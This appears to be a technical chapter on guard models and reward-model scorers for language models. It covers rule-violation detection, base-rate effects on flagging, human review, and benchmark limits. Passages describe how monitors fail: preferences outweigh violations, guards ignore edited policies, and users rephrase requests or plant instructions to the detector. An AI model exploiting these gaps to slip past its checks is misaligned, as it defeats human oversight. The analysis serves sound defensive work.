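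Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 improved safety only slightly and caused needless interruptions in harmless reasoning. Accuracy on the same test fell from 65.0% to 61.4% for one model and from 64.7% to 60.5% for another.

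## Detecting breaches of written rules

A guard model that labels outputs as safe or unsafe applies the definition of safety in its training data. Many operators have their own narrower rules. A bank may not want its chatbot to recommend investments, and a publisher of children's books may ban any mention of alcohol. To enforce such a rule, an operator needs a scorer that flags outputs breaking it.

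### Why a low preference score is not evidence of a violation

A reward model trained on comparisons combines everything that influenced the annotators into one number. An answer can score low because it is wrong, rude, dull or forbidden, and the score doesn't show which. A forbidden answer can also score high. Suppose a bank forbids its chatbot to recommend funds. People may well prefer an answer that names a fund to buy over one that explains what funds are, and annotators who have never seen the bank's rule have no reason to mark the recommendation down.

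*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports on an OpenAI reward model trained to judge only helpfulness. On requests that a chatbot should refuse, the model's scores did not separate good refusals, clumsy refusals and answers with the forbidden material, so no threshold would have picked out the violations. The model had seen no unsafe requests in training. OpenAI's first attempt to add them produced a chatbot that refused every safe request in the test, because too few of the new comparisons showed a refusal as the worse answer.

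Optimizing for preference can make rule violations more common. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a DeepMind chatbot to maximize preference scores alone. People liked its replies much more, but they could also get it to break rules more often.

The remedy is to give the scorer the rule as part of its input. The scorer then produces a separate number for each rule $\rho$:

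$$q_\rho(x,y) = P(\text{output } y \text{ follows rule } \rho \mid x)$$

Labelers judge whether an output broke the rule, rather than which of two outputs they prefer, so the score has an absolute meaning if it is well calibrated.

### Sparrow's rule model

Glaese and colleagues built such a detector for Sparrow, a chatbot based on the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla that could search Google. They wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow. Some were meant to prevent harm, such as a rule against making threats, and others to keep it useful, such as a rule to stay on topic. Sparrow was also not allowed to claim to have a body or offer financial advice.

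To collect examples, the team showed paid participants one rule at a time and asked them to get the chatbot to break it in conversation. The participants then rated the result on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The team dropped the "unsure" ratings and merged the rest into two classes. This adversarial probing produced 14,576 dialogues, in which violations were much more common than they would be in ordinary use. The share of ratings that recorded a violation ranged from 8% for legal advice to 41% for claims to have feelings.

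Specific rules also made the labels more consistent. When two people judged the same dialogue, their agreement was 0.53 on whether it broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A general question about harm is still useful because no list of rules is complete. At least 19 of 566 dialogues used to probe for harm in general contained a kind of harm that no specific rule covered.

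The rule model is Chinchilla, trained to classify whether Sparrow followed a given rule in a dialogue. Its prompt contains the dialogue, then the question about the rule, and training raises the probability of "Yes" or "No" as the next word, depending on the label. One model handles all the rules. Because the dialogue comes before the rule in the prompt, the software can process the dialogue once and reuse the result for every rule.

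The team saved memory in a similar way. They fine-tuned only the last 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers, so the rule model, the preference model and the chatbot could share the other 64. Together the three networks need 112 layers instead of 240.

Glaese and colleagues compared this design with a single classifier that predicts whether a dialogue breaks any rule, using the same 538 dialogues. The rule model scored each dialogue by its highest violation probability for any rule. It ranked a violating dialogue above a compliant one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the single classifier. With half the training data, these figures fell to 81% and 69%. Some of the gap may come from the output format, because the single classifier used a new scalar layer instead of the words "Yes" and "No".

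### How Sparrow combined rules and preferences

For each turn of a conversation, Sparrow generated eight candidates and showed the user one:

1. Write four replies without searching.
2. Write two search queries and take up to two results from each.
3. Write one reply based on each search result.
4. Score all eight replies and show the one with the highest score.

The score combines a preference score $p$ with the probabilities $q_i$ that the reply follows each of $n$ rules:

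$$R = \frac{e^{p}}{e^{p} + e^{\bar p}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average preference score on held-out data. The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer the reply to an average one. The other factor is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

With 23 rules, this mean hardly reacts to a single violation. If a reply follows one rule with probability 0.01 and all the others with probability 1, the factor is $0.01^{1/23}$, or 0.82. A near-certain violation lowers the score by only 18%. Suppose a user asks where to put some savings:

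| Reply | Preference score above average | Preference factor | Rule factor | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a particular fund | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Explains the main kinds of fund | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Declines to answer | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |

Sparrow would show the recommendation even though its rule model gives a 99% probability that this breaks the rule on financial advice. Adding rules makes the problem worse, because the same violation would lower the score by 60% with five rules but by less than 5% with 100.

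However, preference can outweigh a violation only up to a point, because the preference factor never exceeds 1. The violating reply therefore scores at most 0.82, and a fully compliant reply always beats it if its preference score is at least 1.51 points above average. A violating reply wins mainly when the compliant candidates are mediocre, which is likely when people want the forbidden answer.

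Multiplying the probabilities without taking the root would remove this weakness but would penalize slight doubts heavily. A reply that follows each of 23 rules with probability 0.97 would get a factor of 0.50.

A hard veto avoids both problems. The program discards every candidate that scores below a threshold on any rule and ranks the rest by preference, as LaMDA did with its single safety score. In the example, any threshold above 0.01 removes the recommendation. A veto also raises more false alarms. If each of 23 checks wrongly rejects 1% of compliant replies, and the errors are independent, 21% of compliant replies fail at least one check. An operator can limit these false alarms by applying the veto only to serious rules and leaving others, such as avoiding repetition, in the average.

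### What the full system achieved

In the final tests, participants tried to make Sparrow break one of 18 rules, and the full system broke the rule in 8% of conversations. This system was trained with reinforcement learning against both scorers and also reranked eight replies, so the 8% is not the effect of reranking alone. Glaese and colleagues report that reranking consistently made people prefer the replies, but they credit fine-tuning with lowering the violation rate. That fits the formula, in which the preference score can outweigh a broken rule.

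The methods did not reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest three reasons. Sparrow often found web pages that supported a medical answer or a stereotype. To protect participants' well-being, the team had collected less data on some rules. And many of the people who compared replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have unknowingly chosen replies that broke them.

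A shortage of data can't explain all five. The team had 1,168 ratings for medical advice and 1,022 for legal advice, each about twice the 517 for threats, which is not one of the five rules. For medical and legal questions, the other two explanations are more plausible, since many users want a confident answer with a source.

### Scoring small propositions

OpenAI's rule-based rewards break a policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply, for example that it contains a short apology, refuses the request or criticizes the user's morals. A language model reads the reply with instructions and examples, and the score for a proposition is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true. Mu and colleagues observed that language models judge single propositions more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once.

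Whether a proposition counts for or against a reply depends on the request. A refusal is right when someone asks for help with a crime and wrong when someone asks for a summary of a news report about one. Each type of request therefore has its own weights $w_i$, and the total score is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ is the ordinary reward model's score. Most of the $\phi_i$ are proposition probabilities, and the others combine several propositions into a class such as "ideal". With made-up weights and a request for help with a crime, the sum works like this:

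| Proposition | Weight | Polite refusal | Scolding refusal | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Apologizes briefly | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Criticizes the user | −1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Contains forbidden material | −3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum | | 1.32 | 0.07 | −2.83 |

To find the real weights, Mu and colleagues generated replies of known quality, such as one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one with forbidden material. For each pair with a better reply $a$ and a worse reply $b$, the loss is

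$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in minutes. The researchers labeled only 518 replies by hand, which they used to adjust the grader's prompts.

The method needs a strong grader. The largest one judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, compared with 74.8% for a model trained with about 0.5% as much compute and only 43.8% for the smallest model. The method also suits clear-cut requirements better than vague ones, because it is hard to capture what makes an essay good in a list of yes-or-no statements.

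OpenAI built these scores for reinforcement learning, but they can also be used to flag outputs. In their evaluations, Mu and colleagues used a threshold set on the labeled replies to judge each proposition true or false, then counted the outputs with forbidden material. A reviewer can see from such a flag which proposition was true. Flagging this way is also safer than setting a threshold on the total, where a high helpfulness score can offset a violation. In the example, the full answer would still have the higher total if its helpfulness score were more than 4.15 points above that of the polite refusal.

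### Scorers that read the policy at inference time

Sparrow's rule model was trained on labeled violations of every rule it checked, and OpenAI had to adjust its grader's prompt for each proposition. Newer guard models take the whole policy as text, so an operator can change a rule by editing a sentence.

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, present a scorer of this kind from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, the Configurable Safety Reward Model. Its input is a conversation, the reply to judge and a list of categories, each with a description of what is allowed. One test policy, for a game developer, permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another, for a book publisher in the Arab world, bans references to alcohol, so characters may meet for coffee but not in a bar. If $u$ is the policy, the score is

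$$s(x,y,u) = \log \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid x,y,u)}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid x,y,u)}$$

A model that always trains on the same policy can learn to ignore it, so the researchers varied the policy in two ways while leaving the real conversations unchanged.

One method varies the list of categories between training examples. For each conversation, a language model writes one new category that the reply would violate and another that it would not. The software then drops some of the original categories at random and may add the new ones. The correct label is "unsafe" if the reply violates any category on the final list, and "safe" otherwise. The same reply can therefore be labeled unsafe in one training example and safe in another.

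The other way changes how strict a category is. A language model lists kinds of violation within the category, orders them by severity and writes descriptions that forbid more or fewer of them. For a strict and a lenient description of the same category, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y,u_{\text{lenient}}) - s(x,y,u_{\text{strict}})\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that it compares two policies for one reply instead of two replies to one prompt. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would teach the model that stricter policies make replies safer.) Language models don't always follow instructions, so the researchers kept a pair only if a statistical test confirmed that the strict description flagged more than 95% of what the lenient one flagged.

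The usual measure for such detectors is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flags that are real violations, and recall is the share of violations that the detector flags. On CoSApien, a set of 200 prompts with policies like those of the game developer and the publisher, the model reached an F1 of 94.6%, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. When trained without the invented categories, it scored 81.5%.

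DynaBench, with 543 conversations and long lists of varied rules, was harder. The model's F1 was 75.8%, compared with 73.4% for the Llama model it was based on. Many of the policies were too long for the model's input, so a keyword search first picked the 20 rules that best matched the conversation, and the model couldn't detect breaches of any rule the search left out.

Size and reasoning also affect accuracy. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with 3 billion parameters that receives the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. It scores the text in a single pass, and a score above 0.5 counts as a violation. In training, the same harmful text appeared with a question about the harm it contains and with another about a related harm it doesn't contain, so the model could not succeed by recognizing harmful text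 in general.

Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3% on categories drawn up separately from those in training, compared with 94.1% for a 20-billion-parameter guard model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. An operator who checks every output may accept the three-point gap because Shieldstral answers much faster. But the test shows less about unusual rules, such as a ban on mentioning alcohol, because most of its categories divide familiar harms such as violence, fraud and hate speech in new ways.

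### Whether the policy changes the verdict

A guard can score well on such tests and still rely partly on a built-in notion of harm instead of the written policy. Jiang and colleagues checked for this by removing rules and seeing whether the flags disappeared. They used replies that each violated a single category. With the full policy, their model flagged 84.3% of the replies. When they deleted the violated category, it still flagged about 72%, although the policy no longer forbade them. When they replaced the category with one that explicitly allowed the content, the figure fell to 13.5%. An operator who wants to permit something should therefore explicitly allow it in the policy, not just leave out the prohibition.

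Two other guards, Qwen3-4B and DynaGuard-8B, behaved the same way in an experiment cited in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026). They seldom changed a verdict to safe after the researchers removed the violated rule. The audit's own test of another guard, LPG-4B, was more encouraging. In 200 cases with violations, LPG-4B correctly gave the position of the broken rule 91% to 95% of the time, even when the auditors shuffled the rules or added irrelevant ones.

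A policy can also contradict itself, for instance when two departments write different parts of it. Jiang and colleagues tested their model on 599 replies, giving it a clause that forbade the content, a clause that allowed it, or both.

| Category | Replies | Flagged, forbidden only | Flagged, allowed only | Flagged, both clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 166 | 94.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% |
| Privacy | 68 | 95.6% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
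| Hate speech | 29 | 79.3% | 10.3% | 58.6% |
| Financial crime | 35 | 94.3% | 2.9% | 82.9% |
| All 13 categories | 599 | 91% | 2% | 27% |

Given a contradictory policy, the model let through nearly three quarters of all the replies, which is a large bias towards permission, although the paper describes it as mild. The bias also varied so much between categories that an operator could not predict which clause the model would follow. A policy needs to state an order of precedence, and the operator still has to test whether the model applies it.

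### Policies for agents

A scorer may need to check an agent's actions as well as its words. Sending a document may be routine at one company but break the rules at another, and a transfer may be allowed only up to a certain amount. To check actions, the scorer has to read a trajectory, which is the record of the user's request, the agent's actions and the results its tools returned.

In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models that read a trajectory and a policy of up to 100 rules, write a short analysis and list the rules that the agent broke. They made training examples by keeping a trajectory and changing the policy, or by keeping the policy and changing what the agent did. Small differences in either can change the answer. For example, an agent whose tool call fails has broken a rule against attempting the action but not one against completing it. On 1,000 test cases,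 half of them violations, the 8-billion-parameter version had a precision of 96.25% and a recall of 82.2%. It listed exactly the right rules in 77.1% of cases, which helps a reviewer who has to look up a specific rule.

AdaGuard needs someone to supply the right policy. In a large organization, different rules may apply to a personal folder and a shared server. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose the relevant policies. The model reads a trajectory and a short description of each policy in a library, requests the full text of up to five policies, then gives its reasons and a verdict. During training, the researchers shuffled the policies and added decoys so that the model could not rely on policy names or positions.

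RePolicy's F1 averaged 88.15% over six tests, ahead of 84.17% for the general model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Choosing policies accounted for little of that score, since a version trained without that step reached 85.83%. RePolicy's results varied widely between tests. It scored 62.8% on one and 99.2% on another, but the second contains only unsafe trajectories, so a program that flagged everything would score 100% on it.

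### The base-rate problem

Most of these tests contain about as many violations as compliant outputs, but in ordinary use violations may be rare. Suppose one output in 1,000 breaks a rule, and a detector catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant outputs. Among 100,000 outputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 violations and 999 of the 99,900 compliant outputs. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9%, would be correct.

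The arithmetic is the same as for the ceiling on retrying, with flags in place of released outputs and violations in place of good ones. For the same detector and 100,000 outputs, the result depends heavily on how common violations are:

| Violations | Violations flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
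| 10 | 9 or 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

When violations are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than recall. At one violation per 1,000, raising recall from 95% to 100% would barely change the share of flags that are real, which is 9%. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

AdaGuard's good test score can mislead, because most of its flags would be wrong if violations were rare. Its precision and recall imply 411 correct flags, plus 16 false alarms on the 500 compliant cases, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. (Up to 8 of the 16 may be malformed answers, which the test counts as errors.) About 96% of its flags were correct on the test, but only about 2.5% would be if one case in 1,000 were a violation. On DynaBench, whose rules come from a different source, Feng and colleagues' figures imply false alarms on 21% of compliant conversations. At the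 same violation rate, only about one flag in 290 would be correct.

### Blocking, human review and logging

In the example with 1,094 flags, automatic blocking stops 95 violations and 999 acceptable outputs. If blocking an acceptable output does one unit of harm, automatic blocking is worthwhile only when a violation would do more than about 10.5 units. That ratio is easy to justify for a rule against giving instructions that could get someone killed, but not for a rule about tone.

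Human review makes better use of such a detector. At two minutes per output, one person could check all 1,094 flags in about 36 hours, while reading all 100,000 outputs would take more than 3,300. Violations are 87 times as common among the flags as among all outputs. But review is too slow for a live conversation, and reviewers may become careless when ten flags out of eleven are false alarms. A slower, more accurate guard can check the flags first. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and its errors were independent of the first's, about 90 violations and 10 false alarms would be left. Guards trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

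Logging a flag without acting on it does no harm to users, so an operator can set a low threshold and catch more violations. But the number of flags is a poor measure of the number of violations. In the example, 1.09% of outputs are flagged and only 0.1% are violations. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because users began to ask about a new topic, the log would contain about 100 more flags, about as many as if violations had doubled. Someone has to check a random sample of the flagged outputs to tell which has happened. Checking unflagged outputs for missed violations is harder, because a random sample of 1,000 has only a 5% chance of including one of the five that were missed.

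An operator can also match the response to the risk. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a guard that checks an agent's tool call before it runs, then lets it pass, monitors it, verifies it, modifies it or blocks it. An uncertain flag might lead only to monitoring for a minor, reversible action, but to verification for a large payment. A guard that checks completed trajectories can support an investigation, but it can't stop a payment that has already gone out. Feng and colleagues advise keeping human review for decisions with serious consequences.

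All these figures apply only when users are not trying to get past the detector. Users who are trying will change their requests until something passes, so recall measured on ordinary outputs overstates how many of their violations the detector will catch. They can also put instructions to the detector in the text it reads. AdaGuard therefore keeps the policy separate from the trajectory and marks the trajectory as untrusted evidence, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

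## Testing a scorer before relying on it

A guard model's precision on a balanced test is a poor guide to its precision in ordinary use, where violations are rare. Benchmark results for reward models can be similarly misleading, because ranking two answers correctly is much easier than picking the best of 64.

### What the usual tests measure

A reward-model benchmark is a set of prompts, each with several answers whose order of quality is already known. Researchers run the reward model on every answer and compare its order with the known one. They report one or more of these measures:

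- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%.
- Best-of-n accuracy is the share of prompts for which the best answer scores above all the others. With four answers, guessing gives 25%.
- Full-ranking accuracy is the share of prompts for which the scores put every answer in its correct place. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so guessing gives about 4%.

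These measures depend only on the order of the scores, which suits models trained on comparisons. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* favors pairwise error partly for this reason. It also points out that the number of comparisons needed to learn exact scores can grow exponentially with the largest reward. If one answer deserves 10 points more than another, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts one dissenting vote in about 22,000, so a realistic number of votes can't distinguish a 10-point lead from a 12-point one. But a good result on these measures is no evidence that a fixed threshold will work across prompts.

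### Why accuracy on pairs is not enough

Suppose one of $n$ candidate answers is right and the others are wrong, and the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread. The table shows how often each of two scorers with different pairwise accuracy gives the right answer the highest score.

| Candidates | 90% accurate on pairs | 70% accurate on pairs | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
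| 2 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 78% | 47% | 25% |
| 16 | 53% | 19% | 6% |
| 64 | 32% | 7% | 2% |

Multiplying together fifteen factors of 0.9, one for each rival, would give only 21%. The real figure is higher because the same right answer is in every comparison, so if it scores high, it beats most of the rivals at once. A larger sample usually contains more good answers, which makes the choice easier. The table therefore applies to hard prompts and to benchmarks with only one right answer.

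Average accuracy over pairs also doesn't show where the errors are. Only 1% of random pairs consist of two outputs from the top tenth, but a set of 64 samples contains at least two such outputs 99% of the time. A scorer that is perfect except that it puts the top tenth in random order is 99.5% accurate on random pairs. With many samples, best-of-n using this scorer returns a random member of the top tenth, which for normally distributed quality is on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect scorer would average 2.34 with 64 samples and 3.24 with 1,000. If the scorer reversed the order of the top tenth instead, it would still be 99% accurate on pairs, but with ever more samples the quality of the chosen output would fall towards 1.28.

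*Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly attributes over-optimization in reinforcement learning mainly to scoring errors among high-reward outputs, because the ideal fine-tuned model weights each output by the exponential of its score. If a scorer makes such errors, results can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI's second reward model benchmark, uses a harder test than the usual choice between two answers. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones. About 70% of the prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and that earlier tests had not used. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety and staying on topic.

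A sixth set, called Ties, has questions with many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A scorer does well on it if every correct answer scores above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A scorer that rated "red" far above "green" would lose points, and under best-of-n it would make the chatbot answer "red" nearly every time.

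Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best model in the published table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% for staying on topic but only 66.3% for precise instructions. The scorer with the highest average is not always the best one for a particular use. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model on two sets of preference data. The first version averaged 63.5% and the second 66.7%, but the first was better at spotting factual errors, by 74.3% to 62.9%. A service that answers factual questions should therefore choose the first.

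To test whether RewardBench 2 predicts results in use, Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. A model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its picks. This is strong evidence that the benchmark can separate good scorers from poor ones, but weaker evidence that it can separate two leading scorers, because the 113 models varied widely in quality. All the answers also came from one base model, and the test did not go beyond $n = 16$, where over-optimization is usually mild.

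The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the scorers to fine-tune Tulu 3 8B SFT, which began with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Scorers built on this model and trained on the same prompts used in fine-tuning raised that average to roughly 60, though their benchmark results ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%. But some of the highest-ranked scorers hardly helped, and other benchmarks didn't predict this either. These scorers were built on a different language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or trained on comparisons for different prompts from those used in fine-tuning. Using a different starting model hurt results the most, even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model.

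There are two likely reasons why the match matters more in reinforcement learning, though the experiments don't establish either. First, reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its starting point than best-of-16 does, so the scorer has to judge less familiar outputs, and each error affects what the model writes next. A scorer built on the same language model may represent those outputs more accurately. Second, reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores, while best-of-n uses only their order. Malik and colleagues cite work by Noam Razin and others showing that training depends on the variance of a scorer's ratings as well as on its accuracy. If a scorer ranks every output correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, best-of-n still works perfectly, but training gets a weak signal.

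### Style and subtle errors

Many early benchmarks took the good answer from a strong model and the bad one from a weak model, so a scorer could pass by recognizing the strong model's style. That ability doesn't help in best-of-n, where all candidates come from the same model. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removed this shortcut by using GPT-4o for nearly all the answers, right and wrong. It also included three versions of each answer: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists.

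In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing the word "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong explanation scored 4.66, so reranking would have selected it over the correct one.

The model with the best overall result in 2024 chose the correct answer in 74.7% of pairs where both answers had the same style. Its accuracy was 89.0% when style favored the correct answer. When style favored the wrong one, its accuracy fell to 46.6%, which is worse than guessing, and to 28.4% for mathematics. Some models with lower averages did better when style favored the wrong answer, including NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter scorer at 56.1%. The benchmark's correlation with the results of reinforcement learning,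 which the paper calls strong, was 0.55 in an experiment with only four scorers and could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$).

### Different users and different wording

Most benchmarks assume that one answer is best for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a scorer can follow a stated preference. Each of its 1,097 cases has four acceptable answers in different styles and, for each answer, a prompt that makes it the best fit. In a case about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer suits a request for a legal definition, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

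| Scorer | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ranks all four at once | 58.23% | 36.84% | 1.64% |

The scorers in the top two rows did best of the 24 set-ups, both on pairs and on best of four. Both are about 70% accurate on pairs and pick the best of four answers about half the time, close to the 47% that the simple model with normal scores predicts. But they differ greatly in stability. Rewording the prompt changed the large language model's ranking in five cases out of six. If an operator uses such a judge for reranking, two users who make the same request in different words will probably get different kinds of answer. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers in the test, so results may differ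 for real users' requests.

Preferences that users never state are even harder to score. In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), people checked 2,830 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair were accurate and helpful, but one met a particular user's needs better. The best scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, reached at most 75.94% in any of the three subject areas. Most scorers did worse when given the user's past questions as raw text, but recovered when another model first turned those questions into a list of likely needs.

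Ma and colleagues also compared the benchmark's ranking of six scorers with how the scorers performed in best-of-16 selection and reinforcement learning. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, better than those for two older personalized tests. With only six scorers, correlations this low are indistinguishable from zero, although Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of performance in use. A benchmark built for personal preferences is therefore not yet a reliable way to choose a scorer for that purpose.

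### Long reports

An agent that searches the web may write a report thousands of words long, far longer than the chat answers that most reward models train on. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sorts 866 such reports into 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four. Reports grouped together differ in length by no more than 10%, so a scorer can't succeed by preferring the longest.

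| Scorer | Pairs | Best of three | Best of four | Full ranking of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, scalar | 66.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% | 48.5% |

GPT-4.1 was the best of 19 models on pairs but one of the weaker language models at picking the best of three, so pairwise accuracy would have been a poor basis for choosing a reranker. The pairs and larger groups contain different reports, so their difficulty may differ, and some models did better on groups of three than on pairs. There are only 33 groups of four, so the margin of error in the last two columns is around 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have had an advantage because the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro helped set the correct order for many of the reports, although people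 with doctoral training checked the results.

Language models that compared the reports side by side generally beat scalar reward models here. When the same language models scored each report separately, their accuracy dropped by 25 to 28 points on average. They gave most reports 80 or 85 out of 100, which produced many ties. That is a serious problem for a filter, which has to judge each report on its own. However, changing the order of the reports in a side-by-side comparison moved accuracy by as much as 7 points.

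Liu and colleagues also examined 52 errors by hand. In 63.5% of them, the judge had assessed the report on qualities outside the expert criteria. Some judges favored dense tables and figures even when the numbers had no source. An operator can reduce such errors by giving the judge a written list of what a good report must contain.

### Preferences inherited from pretraining

When several candidates are equally good, the scorer's biases unrelated to quality determine which one the user sees. Some of these biases come from the language model that developers started with, before they trained it on comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading scorers built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each scorer rated every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing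 ever?"

One developer had trained two scorers on the same preference data, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". Across all ten scorers, on 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based ones ranked words about achievement and independence higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed on 27 negative versions, which asked for things such as "the worst thing ever". This is consistent with the same preferences. The probabilities that the original language models gave to these words differed in the same way.

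Christian and colleagues then trained their own scorers on both models with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. It took about 100,000 comparisons to offset most of the gap. That many did not close the gap between scorers built on either model and those built on Qwen, a Chinese model family. The main tests used one-word answers, so they don't show how much the preference affects the choice between two full paragraphs.

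### Social bias and benchmark rank

A high benchmark rank does not rule out social bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models on sentence pairs in which one continuation fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. These are the results for a popular scorer, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2:

| Subject of the stereotype | Pairs | Contradicting continuation scored higher |
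|---|---|---|
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite tendencies cancel out. Among 24 models with published results on the original RewardBench, those with higher benchmark scores tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation for gender was −0.37, which could be due to chance. The correlations for race and religion disappeared among models built on the same base, so they may reflect the leading developers' choice of base model more than the quality of the scorers.

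A scorer that avoids stereotypes can rank irrelevant text above relevant text. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez expect best-of-n with such a scorer to rank relevant replies lower, but they did not test this. The 56% figure depended heavily on the prompt. When they explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, the same model scored the relevant sentence higher in 87% of pairs.

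Selection can turn a moderate preference into a large skew. Suppose a base model writes two kinds of reply equally often and equally well, but the scorer rates one kind half a standard deviation higher on average. The scorer then rates that kind higher in 64% of mixed pairs, which is also how often the Skywork model favored gender stereotypes. The favored kind makes up 50% of single samples, but 63% of replies with best-of-4, 71% with best-of-16 and 77% with best-of-64. Similarly, if a filter passes 69% of the favored kind and 50% of the other, the favored kind makes up 58% of what users see.

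Each reply may be acceptable on its own, so users and reviewers won't notice the skew from single conversations. The skew is also in the same direction for all users, because the same scorer chooses every reply. An operator can detect it by comparing how often a feature, such as the pronoun used for a nurse, appears in random samples and in selected replies.

### A test on the operator's own prompts

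Published benchmarks can narrow the list of scorers, but they can't show how many samples a scorer can handle with a particular base model and particular users. An operator can measure this directly:

1. Collect about 200 prompts from real use.
2. Draw 64 outputs for each, with the settings planned for the product, and score them.
3. For each prompt, take the first output, then the highest-scoring of the first 4, of the first 16 and of all 64.
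4. Shuffle these outputs and have people mark each as acceptable or not, without showing them the scores or the value of $n$.
5. Plot the share of acceptable outputs against $n$ and look for the peak.

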